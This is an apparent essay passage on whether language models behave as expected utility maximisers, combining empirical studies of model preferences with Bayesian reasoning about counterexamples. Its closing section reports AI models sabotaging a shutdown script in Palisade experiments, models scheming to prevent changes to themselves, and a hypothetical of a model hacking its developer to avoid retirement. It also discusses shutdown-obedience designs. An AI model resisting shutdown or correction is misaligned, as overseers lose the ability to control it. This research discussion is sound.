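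Buchanan and Foster describe each portfolio by its expected return and standard deviation, and have the models answer with a single token, a small unit of text. They prove that a model answering this way always chooses as if it added a random term to its internal score for each answer and picked the answer with the highest total. This holds for any model that picks its words in the standard way, however erratic its scores, so again we learn little from the representation alone. We need to know whether the scores depend on the portfolios in a stable way.

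The twelve AI models tested largely chose between portfolios as expected utility maximisers would. None preferred a plainly worse portfolio, and their transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 to 1. All were averse to risk, but the most cautious penalised it nearly four times as heavily as the least cautious. Buchanan and Foster then trained Llama 3.1 8B towards a risk penalty of 0.0045, and its choices between new portfolios implied a penalty of 0.00456. Within a narrow set of choices, developers can therefore train a language model to follow a given utility function and confirm that it does.

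Models seem to comply with the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms more often when they can reason in writing before answering, according to *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026), which tested all four. In the tests of continuity and independence, though, the models were told to maximise money, so a good score on those tests partly reflects doing arithmetic and following instructions.

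With reasoning enabled, the small model Qwen3 4B chose gambles almost exactly when they paid more on average than the sure amount. But when told to act frightened, it almost never gambled, whatever the odds. When asked to choose between $20 and $30, it wrote in its reasoning that an AI can't receive money and that the user might be testing it, then chose the $30. For this model, the outcome that matters may be giving the answer the user expects. If so, a utility function for money describes how the model plays a role, and we should expect that function to change with the role.

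### Beliefs that don't fit together

Expected utility maximisation also requires an agent's probabilities to obey the laws of probability. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models for the probabilities of related events constructed from stock returns, then calculated the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee by betting against the answers. The answers were substantially inconsistent, and adding irrelevant details to the questions could make the inconsistency ten times worse.

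*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proves that even perfect training on text can leave a model with inconsistent probabilities. If writers in one language endorse a claim 60% of the time and writers in another endorse it 40% of the time, a model that predicts both groups perfectly will give the claim a probability of 60% in the first language and 40% in the second. Suppose the model trades bets that pay £1 if the claim is true, at prices that match its probabilities. A bettor can then buy a bet for 40p in the second language, sell it for 60p in the first, and keep 20p whether or not the claim is true. The language of the question is not evidence about the claim, so an expected utility maximiser would give the same probability in both.

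Language models do very well on some other tests. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, reports that GPT-3.5 had an average efficiency score above 0.997 in an earlier budget experiment, well above that of Dutch adults in a similar one. He notes that the GPT-3.5 tests involved only two goods and fairly few budgets. He also reports a finding that asking a model to play an expert, such as an economist, makes its choices less consistent, and he recommends testing consistency within one role at a time. This is sensible, but the resulting utility function may belong to the role rather than the model.

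### Preferences that don't act as incentives

Utilities are more useful if they predict new kinds of behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted utilities to seven language models' choices about countries, religions, animals and policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average.

The same models then wrote essays, grant proposals and incident reports, and translated from Chinese. Each prompt included a promise that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Each task had two versions, one with an outcome the model ranked high and one with an outcome it ranked low. A panel of language models compared the two pieces without seeing the promises. Across 8,400 pairs, excluding ties, the work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

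Urging the models to make an effort produced work that won 76.8% of the time, so they weren't already writing as well as they could. It is harder to rule out that they didn't believe in the sponsor, but offering to fund something harmful made their work worse than naming no sponsor, so they didn't simply ignore the promises. The fitted utilities summarise answers to "which would you prefer?" well, but on this evidence they don't describe goals that the models work towards in other tasks.

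### Consistent errors and scattered ones

Hägele and colleagues studied what happens when models fail at a task. A system that pursues the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, while a system without a stable goal should fail in different ways. They divide the average error into a consistent part and a scattered part:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the target, and variance is how much the results differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance.

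Suppose a coding program passes a test on 70% of attempts. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average result is 0.3 below the target of 1, so the squared bias is 0.09. The variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and the total error is 0.30, so the error-incoherence is 0.21 / 0.30 = 70%. A program that always fails has an error-incoherence of 0.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. They usually ran at least 30 attempts at each. Errors became more scattered as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer attempts at a question also had more scattered errors than shorter attempts at the same question, even though both were about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models made less scattered errors on easy questions and more scattered errors on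 the hardest ones, though the second trend was less clear.

For a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so a program that improves from 10% to 70% also becomes more "incoherent". This makes comparisons between weak and strong models hard to interpret. But the link to pass rate doesn't explain the finding about long reasoning, because the models were wrong most often on the questions that took longest, and that should have lowered the measure.

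In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that the larger networks learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

Scattered errors are weaker evidence against the model than they may seem, because a chess engine whose only goal is to win can still lose in many different ways. A consistent error can also come from a false belief, even when the goal is right. The results are still evidence against expecting a system's failures on long tasks to look like skilled pursuit of a different goal. But these tasks had clear targets and, in the researchers' view, rewards that matched them. The researchers warn that where the training objective is wrong, consistent errors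 could become the main kind of error as models improve.

### What to expect from more capable systems

Mazeika and colleagues, like Omohundro and Yudkowsky before them, expect more capable systems to look more like expected utility maximisers. The evidence supports this for short choices between clearly described options, where larger models have fewer cyclic preferences and reasoning makes choices more consistent with the axioms. The evidence is much weaker for long tasks.

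Hägele and colleagues give a general reason to doubt that language models maximise expected utility. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning that its state changes step by step, and almost no possible dynamical systems optimise a fixed objective. This is true but proves little, because almost none of them play good chess either, yet training produces some that do. Whether language models optimise a fixed objective depends on how strongly training pushes them towards it.

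Another position is that the model suits ideal agents, but describing limited agents takes several models. The standard ideal is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and picks the actions with the highest expected total reward. AIXI literally maximises expected utility, but no computer could run it. For a language model, we might use a utility function to predict clear preferences, a position bias to predict near-ties, and an error rate that grows with the length of the task. This combination fits the measurements better than a single utility function does, though it is less elegant.

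Richard Ngo proposed in 2025 that we think of agents as coalitions of parts that have their own goals and must agree on what to do. Chawla and colleagues describe a language model as a "parliament of thoughts", and the mixtures they found resemble such a coalition, but their statistical model picks one ranking at random for each answer, whereas the members of a coalition would bargain. Parts that bargained well might even act as one maximiser, as John Wentworth and David Lorell argued about their pizza committee. To support the coalition view, researchers would need to find the parts inside a network, or show that strengthening one of them changes many different choices in the way we would predict from its goal.

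*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post from December 2025, instead models AI motivations by whether they lead a system to behave in ways that training reinforces. Several motivations could do so equally well. A system might want reward itself, want something else and seek reward as a means to it, or have a loose collection of drives that happen to score well. This approach can explain where a system will come close to maximising expected utility without assuming that it does. Training should remove inconsistencies that reduce reward and leave others in place. A coding agent loses reward if it undoes its own work, while few language models lose any for having circular preferences among an athlete, an executive and an old woman. Of the four positions, this one best explains why the same model can be consistent in one task and erratic in another, though it predicts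 little until we know what training rewarded.

### Designs that leave the model on purpose

Some researchers think a safe AI system should not maximise expected utility, or at least should not do so with a single known utility function. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) starts with a robot that maximises expected utility but is unsure what its user wants. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to the user. Acting at once has an expected utility of 2. If the robot asks first, and the user always knows whether to approve, the expected utility is 5. But if the user gives the wrong answer 40% of the time, the expected utility of asking is only 1.8, so the robot acts without asking. A robot that was certain the action was worth 10 would never gain by asking.

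Benavoli and colleagues then drop completeness. Companies often train language models on people's choices between two answers, and people must pick one even if they can't compare them. Someone who can't compare the answers may choose differently each time. A robot that assumes complete preferences will treat these changes as mistakes, and so trust the person less and ask less often. A robot that can record two options as incomparable avoids this error and keeps a reason to leave the decision to the person, but it gets less guidance about what to do when nobody is available to ask. Elliott Thornley's proposal for safe shutdown also uses missing preferences, but in his proposal the AI system lacks them, not the person.

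Finally, Benavoli and colleagues drop the continuity axiom. Suppose a robot gains 50 units of utility from obeying an order to shut down. It will obey if evading the order would let it finish a task worth 40, but not if the task is worth 60. A larger bonus for obedience only raises the value a task must have before the robot disobeys. Dropping continuity lets them give the robot layered preferences instead, so that it compares options by obedience first and considers the task only when they tie. No task can then outweigh an order to shut down. Obedience here means following whichever order is given, so the robot also has no reason to switch itself off when told to keep working.

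The usual drawback of absolute priority is that exact ties are rare, so the task might hardly ever influence what the robot does. If one route through a building has a one-in-a-billion higher chance of making the robot miss a shutdown signal, it will avoid that route, however long the detour. A designer could tell the robot to ignore tiny differences in risk, but those differences add up, like the grains of sugar in the coffee, so its preferences would no longer be transitive.

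Other designs keep a utility function but relax the rules for probabilities. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI from rewards to a much wider class of utility functions over histories. Some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions at some point, so the probabilities they assign add up to less than 1. For example, a hypothesis might give a 40% chance to a future worth 10 and a 40% chance to a future worth 2, and leave the other 20% unassigned.

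If an agent gives a 40% probability to a future worth 10 and 40% to a future worth 2, the missing 20% can be interpreted in two ways. It could be the chance that the agent ceases to exist. If that is worth 0, the expected utility is 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.8. Or the agent could be ignorant about the missing 20%. A cautious rule then assigns it to the worse future, which gives 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2. Wyeth and Hutter prove that AIXI's usual way of adding up rewards is a special case of the cautious rule. Their results on how far a computer could approximate the values are also slightly better for the cautious rule.

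An agent that follows such a rule doesn't have to invent a precise probability where it has no evidence, but it can violate independence. Suppose it knows only that between 40% and 60% of the balls in an urn are red and the rest are black, and it judges each bet by the worst case. A bet that yields 10 if it draws red is then worth 4 to it, and so is the same bet on black. But if a fair coin decides which colour it bets on, its chance of winning is exactly half whatever is in the urn, so the bet is worth 5. Like the mother with one treat, it prefers tossing a coin between the two options to taking either one directly.

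## How much should each case change one's confidence in the model?

An agent that would rather toss a coin between two bets than take either one doesn't maximise expected utility over its winnings. It can still count as a maximiser if its utility function covers whole histories. Whether such a case should change one's confidence in the model depends on which of these claims one has in mind:

- Some utility function represents the agent's behaviour.
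- A named restricted model, with its outcomes or utility functions limited in advance, describes the behaviour well.
- The agent calculates expected utilities and acts on the results.

Observing an agent with a deterministic policy can't count against the claim that some utility function represents it, because Shah's recipe gives a utility function for every such policy. But behaviour that a restricted model excludes can refute that model.

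It is harder to learn from an agent's choices whether it calculates anything. We may have to read its code, or change a utility stored inside it and see whether its behaviour changes as predicted, as we can with the value a chess engine assigns to a draw.

A comment in the online discussion *Expected utility agent* argues that most of what people infer from calling something an expected utility maximiser depends on assumptions that the representation theorems don't supply, such as that it contains an explicit utility function.

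### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule tells us how far an observation should shift our confidence between two hypotheses:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation under one hypothesis ÷ its probability under the other)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a probability of 75%.

Suppose an agent either has a firm ranking of its options or chooses at random, and we think the two equally likely. We offer it every pair from a set of three options and see no cycle. An agent with a firm ranking was certain to produce this result, while a random one had a 75% chance of doing so, so our confidence in the ranking rises from 50% to 57%. With six options, a random agent would avoid cycles only 2.2% of the time, so the same result would raise our confidence to 98%.

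If the model allows no mistakes, a single cycle, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, refutes it. Suppose instead that an agent with a firm ranking of six options picks the lower-ranked one in 5% of its choices between pairs. Over all 15 pairs, it avoids cycles about 60% of the time, whereas an agent choosing at random avoids them about 2% of the time. If we start out thinking the two kinds of agent equally likely, seeing no cycle raises our confidence that the agent has a firm ranking from 50% to 96%, and seeing a cycle lowers it to 29%.

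These figures depend on which rival hypothesis we chose. Suppose the options are sums of money, and we add a third hypothesis, that the agent follows the rule "take the larger sum". If the three hypotheses start out equally likely, seeing no cycle among six options raises the probability of the ranking model from 33% to only 49%, because the result nearly eliminates random choice but is equally likely under the ranking model and the simple rule.

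The starting odds matter too. With even odds between agent and device, Orseau and colleagues gave a triangle moving at random an 8% chance of being an agent, which is a likelihood ratio of about 12 to 1 in favour of a device. If we knew that nine in ten triangles were agents, the same movements would leave a 43% chance that this one was.

An observation that both hypotheses make likely should hardly change our confidence. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares a theory that each new type of weapon sent to Ukraine carries a 2% risk of Putin launching a tactical nuclear weapon with a theory that there is no risk. If we start with even odds, sending three new types of weapon without a launch lowers the probability of the first theory only to 48.5%. Similarly, we learn very little about expected utility from watching someone choose £6 over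 £5 three times.

The same rule applies to the claim that an agent calculates. Suppose we think it equally likely that a walker calculates expected utilities and that she just takes her umbrella whenever the forecast is above 20%. Watching her on twenty more mornings leaves us at 50%, because both hypotheses predict the same choices. Then she has to cross a park with sprinklers on a dry day. If we think a walker who calculates would take the umbrella with 90% probability, and one who follows the forecast rule with 10%, seeing her take it raises our confidence that she calculates to 90%. But a different rule, such as "take it whenever I might get wet", would also predict this choice, so we would have to test that too.

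### When a counterexample rests on a misunderstanding

Suppose a reader thinks that an expected utility maximiser can't turn down a bet that pays off on average. People often turn down such bets, so the reader's confidence that the model describes choices about money falls from 60% to 30%. The reader then learns that a maximiser with square-root utility turns down many of these bets too. If nothing else has changed, their confidence should go back to 60%. It should rise above 60% only if they have a further reason, such as evidence that the model predicted people's refusals better than rival models did.

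However, the reader should raise their estimate of how much the model *covers*. If they had listed twenty kinds of behaviour and thought the model excluded eight, they should now think it excludes seven. They might also suspect that the same mistake affected other items on the list.

Learning that a model allows more patterns of choice can weaken the evidence that it fits. Suppose a walker chooses between two options after each of ten forecasts, so her choices can form 1,024 patterns. We think the model allows only 11 of these, and her choices form one of them. If we started with even odds between the model and random choice, we should now be 99% confident in the model. But suppose we then discover that we misunderstood the model, and that it allows 512 patterns. Someone choosing at random would fit it half the time, so the same choices should leave us only 67% confident.

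*Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* suggests that people often use the argument from expected utility to AI risk in place of other concerns, which they should debate directly. This seems right. Correcting the misunderstanding makes it more plausible that a future AI system will be a maximiser of some kind, but knowing that it is one would tell us less about it.

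### Changes of mind that one can foresee

If apparent counterexamples keep dissolving, one could argue that we should expect the next one to dissolve and adjust our confidence now, before anyone explains it. This argument depends on a result that Yudkowsky (2007) described in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. For a hypothesis H and a possible observation E,

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

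where P(H | E) is the probability of H given E. Our present confidence must therefore equal the average of the levels it might later reach, weighted by how likely we are to reach each one. A LessWrong reference entry, also called *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, notes that this is the law of total expectation under another name.

For example, if we start the test with three options at 50% confidence in the ranking model, we have an 87.5% chance of seeing no cycle, which would raise our confidence to 57%. We have a 12.5% chance of seeing a cycle, which would lower it to 0%. We can therefore be fairly sure that our confidence will rise, but the average change is zero.

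In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Joe Carlsmith (2023) stresses that the direction of a change of mind can be predictable even though the expected change must be zero. In one of his examples, which he credits to Katja Grace, a passenger on a river boat is 80% sure that there is a waterfall ahead and thinks a waterfall would have a 10% chance of being fatal, so they put their risk of death at 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. The passenger is therefore 80% confident that they will see no sign and raise their estimate to 10%.

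Carlsmith also points out that we should never think there is more than a 1/x chance that our confidence will become x times as high. For example, someone who is 20% confident that a certain restricted model describes language models on long tasks can't consistently think they will probably reach 40% one day, because a more than 50% chance of reaching 40% would already put their expected future confidence above 20%.

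To apply this to counterexamples, we need to estimate how likely the next one is to dissolve. Laplace's rule of succession gives a simple estimate. If something has happened in s out of n similar cases, and we had no idea at the start how common it was, the probability that it will happen in the next case is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

If eight counterexamples out of eight have dissolved, the probability that the ninth will dissolve is 90%. If it does, our estimate for the tenth rises to 91%, and if it doesn't, the estimate falls to 82%. The weighted average of these two figures is again 90%.

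Suppose someone is 80% confident that ordinary utility functions cover most human behaviour, and would drop to 40% if a new counterexample turned out to be genuine. If they think there is a 10% chance that it is genuine, their confidence before anyone has examined it should be 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76%. If they instead drop to 60% every time they hear of a new counterexample, and return to 80% every time someone explains it, they could have foreseen that they were overreacting.

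One can also overcorrect. Carlsmith mentions a tweet that told people to "just update all the way", and worries that someone who is 95% sure of an election result might round up to 100% to avoid a foreseeable change. Someone who expects an apparent counterexample to be explained away could make the same mistake by raising their confidence in the model from 76% to 80% early. There is still a 10% chance that the counterexample is genuine, which would lower their confidence to 40%. That fall is nine times as large as the rise to 80%, so a 10% chance of it keeps the average at 76%.

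Carlsmith also warns against taking one's old estimates too seriously. In 2021, he put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and soon afterwards he more than doubled that estimate. He thinks it is better to admit that the earlier figure was wrong than to keep a new one low for consistency. Someone who discovers that they misunderstood expected utility theory is in a similar position, and can reassess their confidence in the model from scratch, using a better understanding of what it allows.

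### If every counterexample dissolves

A record of explaining away counterexamples may not be evidence about whether a restricted model fits. If people can redescribe outcomes whenever they like, they can explain away all eight counterexamples whatever the agent is like. The record is then equally likely whether the model fits well or badly, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and our confidence that it fits shouldn't change. We should be almost certain that people will explain away the ninth counterexample too, and we should learn nothing about the agent when they do.

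Yudkowsky gives a historical example of this fault. In 1631 Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, wrote that their accusers took an evil life as proof that a woman was a witch, but also took a good life as proof, because witches try to appear virtuous. They treated both fear and calm in prison as signs of guilt. Yudkowsky replies that if a good life is evidence of witchcraft, an evil life must be evidence against it. People who heard about only one trial would not have noticed the problem, and he says this is why scientists write down their predictions in advance.

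We should therefore separate counterexamples that the model can explain using a list of outcomes fixed in advance from those it can explain only after someone adds an outcome to the list. Suppose the original list can handle 80% of alleged counterexamples if the restricted model fits people well, but only 40% if it fits badly. Each case that the original list handles then doubles the odds that the model fits well, and each case that needs a new outcome divides those odds by three. If we start with even odds and the cases are independent, eight explained counterexamples put the odds at 256 to 1 in favour of a good fit if the original list handles them all, but 6,561 to 1 against if they all need new outcomes.

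| Handled by the original list | Needed a new outcome | Confidence that the model fits |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 99.6% |
| 6 | 2 | 88% |
| 5 | 3 | 54% |
| 4 | 4 | 16% |
| 2 | 6 | 0.5% |

In every row, Laplace's rule gives a 90% chance that the ninth apparent counterexample will turn out to fit the model, because the rule uses only the number of earlier counterexamples that turned out to fit, not how each was reconciled with the model.

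We can explain some of the familiar examples using only simple outcomes. These are sums of money for the investor who refuses to stake everything on a startup, jars for the person who wants peanut butter only with jam, and goals for the footballer who varies his penalties. In other examples, we had to add details to the outcomes. For the mother with one treat, we added whether the coin toss was fair, and for Maurice, whether he had passed up a sure million.

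Adding an outcome is sometimes justified, since the original list may have been too short. The polite guest who takes the second-largest slice probably does care about manners. We can check this by making a new prediction, for example that the guest will take the largest slice when nobody else is there. If the prediction succeeds, the new observation gives the longer list some support. The original choice shouldn't count as further support, because we already used it to decide to add manners to the list.

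### Which cases people debate

The cases people discuss are also a poor sample of behaviour. They leave out ordinary choices that fit the model, such as a shopper preferring £6 to £5. Theorists look for choices that seem to break the axioms, so the debated cases make the model look worse than a random sample would. Authors who want to explain the theory have the opposite incentive. They choose apparent counterexamples that they can show to be consistent with it, because these correct common misunderstandings.

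How cases are selected can reverse the conclusion we draw from the same record. Suppose theorists mostly discuss cases that need a new outcome, so that the original list of outcomes handles 40% of the debated cases if the model fits and 30% if it doesn't. If the list handled four cases and four others needed a new outcome, the model's probability would then be 63% instead of 16%. Without some idea of how people chose the cases, we can't tell which figure to use.

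Choices that nobody picked for being puzzling are a better test of a model. Dembo and colleagues tested every participant's budget choices against the same three models, so nobody could add an outcome to make a particular person's choices fit. They found that most participants' choices didn't come close to fitting expected utility, which should change our confidence in it much more than explaining away another paradox would.

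The arguments people hear are also a selected sample. One participant in *Why the focus on expected utility maximisers* argues that people who recognise a bad argument may rationally become less confident in its conclusion. Suppose that defenders of a true claim lead with a sound argument 80% of the time, and defenders of a false claim 40% of the time. Hearing an unsound argument should then lower our confidence from 50% to 25%. But this assumes that people lead with their best argument. If they repeat whichever argument is most popular, hearing an unsound one should lower our confidence much less.

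### Counting hits and excusing misses

Some writers say that people who apply the model to AI systems are too quick to count evidence in its favour. A commenter on *Why corrigibility is hard and important*, a September 2025 post about why AI systems might resist correction, says this of Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and others who are pessimistic about AI. He says they treat it as confirmation of their theory when an AI system is hard to steer, but when someone traces the difficulty to another cause that is easy to fix, they reply that the theory was only ever about superintelligence. He thinks they should be lowering their confidence.

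One of his examples concerns experiments by Palisade Research in which AI models sabotaged a script that would have shut them down. Palisade pointed out that Omohundro had predicted such behaviour in 2008. The AI researcher Neel Nanda later reported that the models seemed confused about what they were supposed to do, and that resistance fell to zero when the prompt said that allowing shutdown mattered more than finishing the task. A Palisade employee replied that this didn't fully explain the results, because models sometimes resisted even after many explicit instructions about which order had priority.

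Bayes' rule helps explain why the dispute about instructions matters more than the original result. Suppose we initially think it equally likely that a model is protecting its goals and that unclear instructions have confused it. If a model protecting its goals would resist shutdown 60% of the time and a confused one 50% of the time, seeing resistance raises the probability that the model is protecting its goals only from 50% to 55%. Now suppose the experimenters clarify the instructions, and resistance would continue 80% of the time if the model were protecting its goals but only 10% of the time if it had been confused. The probability that it is protecting its goals then rises to 91% if resistance continues and falls to 21% if it stops.

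The critic also asked whether anyone would predict that Claude Sonnet 4.5, then a new model, would try to hack into Anthropic to avoid being retired. Another commenter replied that a system with such goals would know the attempt would fail and so would choose a different strategy. A maximiser could reasonably do that, but if hacking would have been evidence of such goals, its absence must be at least slight evidence against them. Carlsmith criticises the same asymmetry, recalling someone who would accept "empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort".

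However, another commenter's defence is consistent with Bayes' rule. He thinks the first believable example of such behaviour is some evidence, and further examples add little unless they are more natural or better investigated. If many people were sure that AI systems could never behave this way, one example is enough to change their minds, and a second should surprise them much less.

Even a clear success may have several explanations. Anna Salamon's *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* considers why language models sometimes scheme to prevent changes to themselves, as a maximiser might. Perhaps almost any mind would do so once it was smart enough, or perhaps the models are imitating what people have written about AI and would act differently if people had written something else. These explanations all predict some scheming, so telling them apart would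 require an experiment, such as training similar models on text with different stories about AI.

Salamon also suggests that many minds may resemble maximisers only locally, as a sphere looks flat from close up. On Earth, the ground falls about 8 centimetres below a flat plane over the first kilometre, but about 78 kilometres over the first thousand. We could make any number of measurements within one village that supported the flat model and still learn little about whether it holds as far as the next continent. Tests of expected utility can mislead us in the same way if they all use similar choices. For example, Zhou and Ackerman's utilities predicted language models' choices well but not how hard the models worked.

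In the discussion of corrigibility, one defender of expected utility maximisation compares it to Newton's theory of gravity. He thinks the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorems are the best available account of rational agents, and that gaps in a theory are not a reason to throw out its predictions. A critic answers that the axioms make far fewer predictions than Newton's theory and don't describe humans, companies, states or language models well. The critic prefers theories that take into account how much computation an agent's decisions require.

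The comparison with Newton would be stronger if the model had a similar record of successful predictions. Even the best available theory can be more likely false than true. If we give one theory a probability of 40% and three rivals 20% each, the first is the best of the four but has a 60% chance of being false. If it implies that AI systems will resist shutdown, and the other three imply that they won't, we should put the chance of resistance at about 40%. That may be more than enough reason to take precautions, but it isn't enough to treat the prediction as settled.
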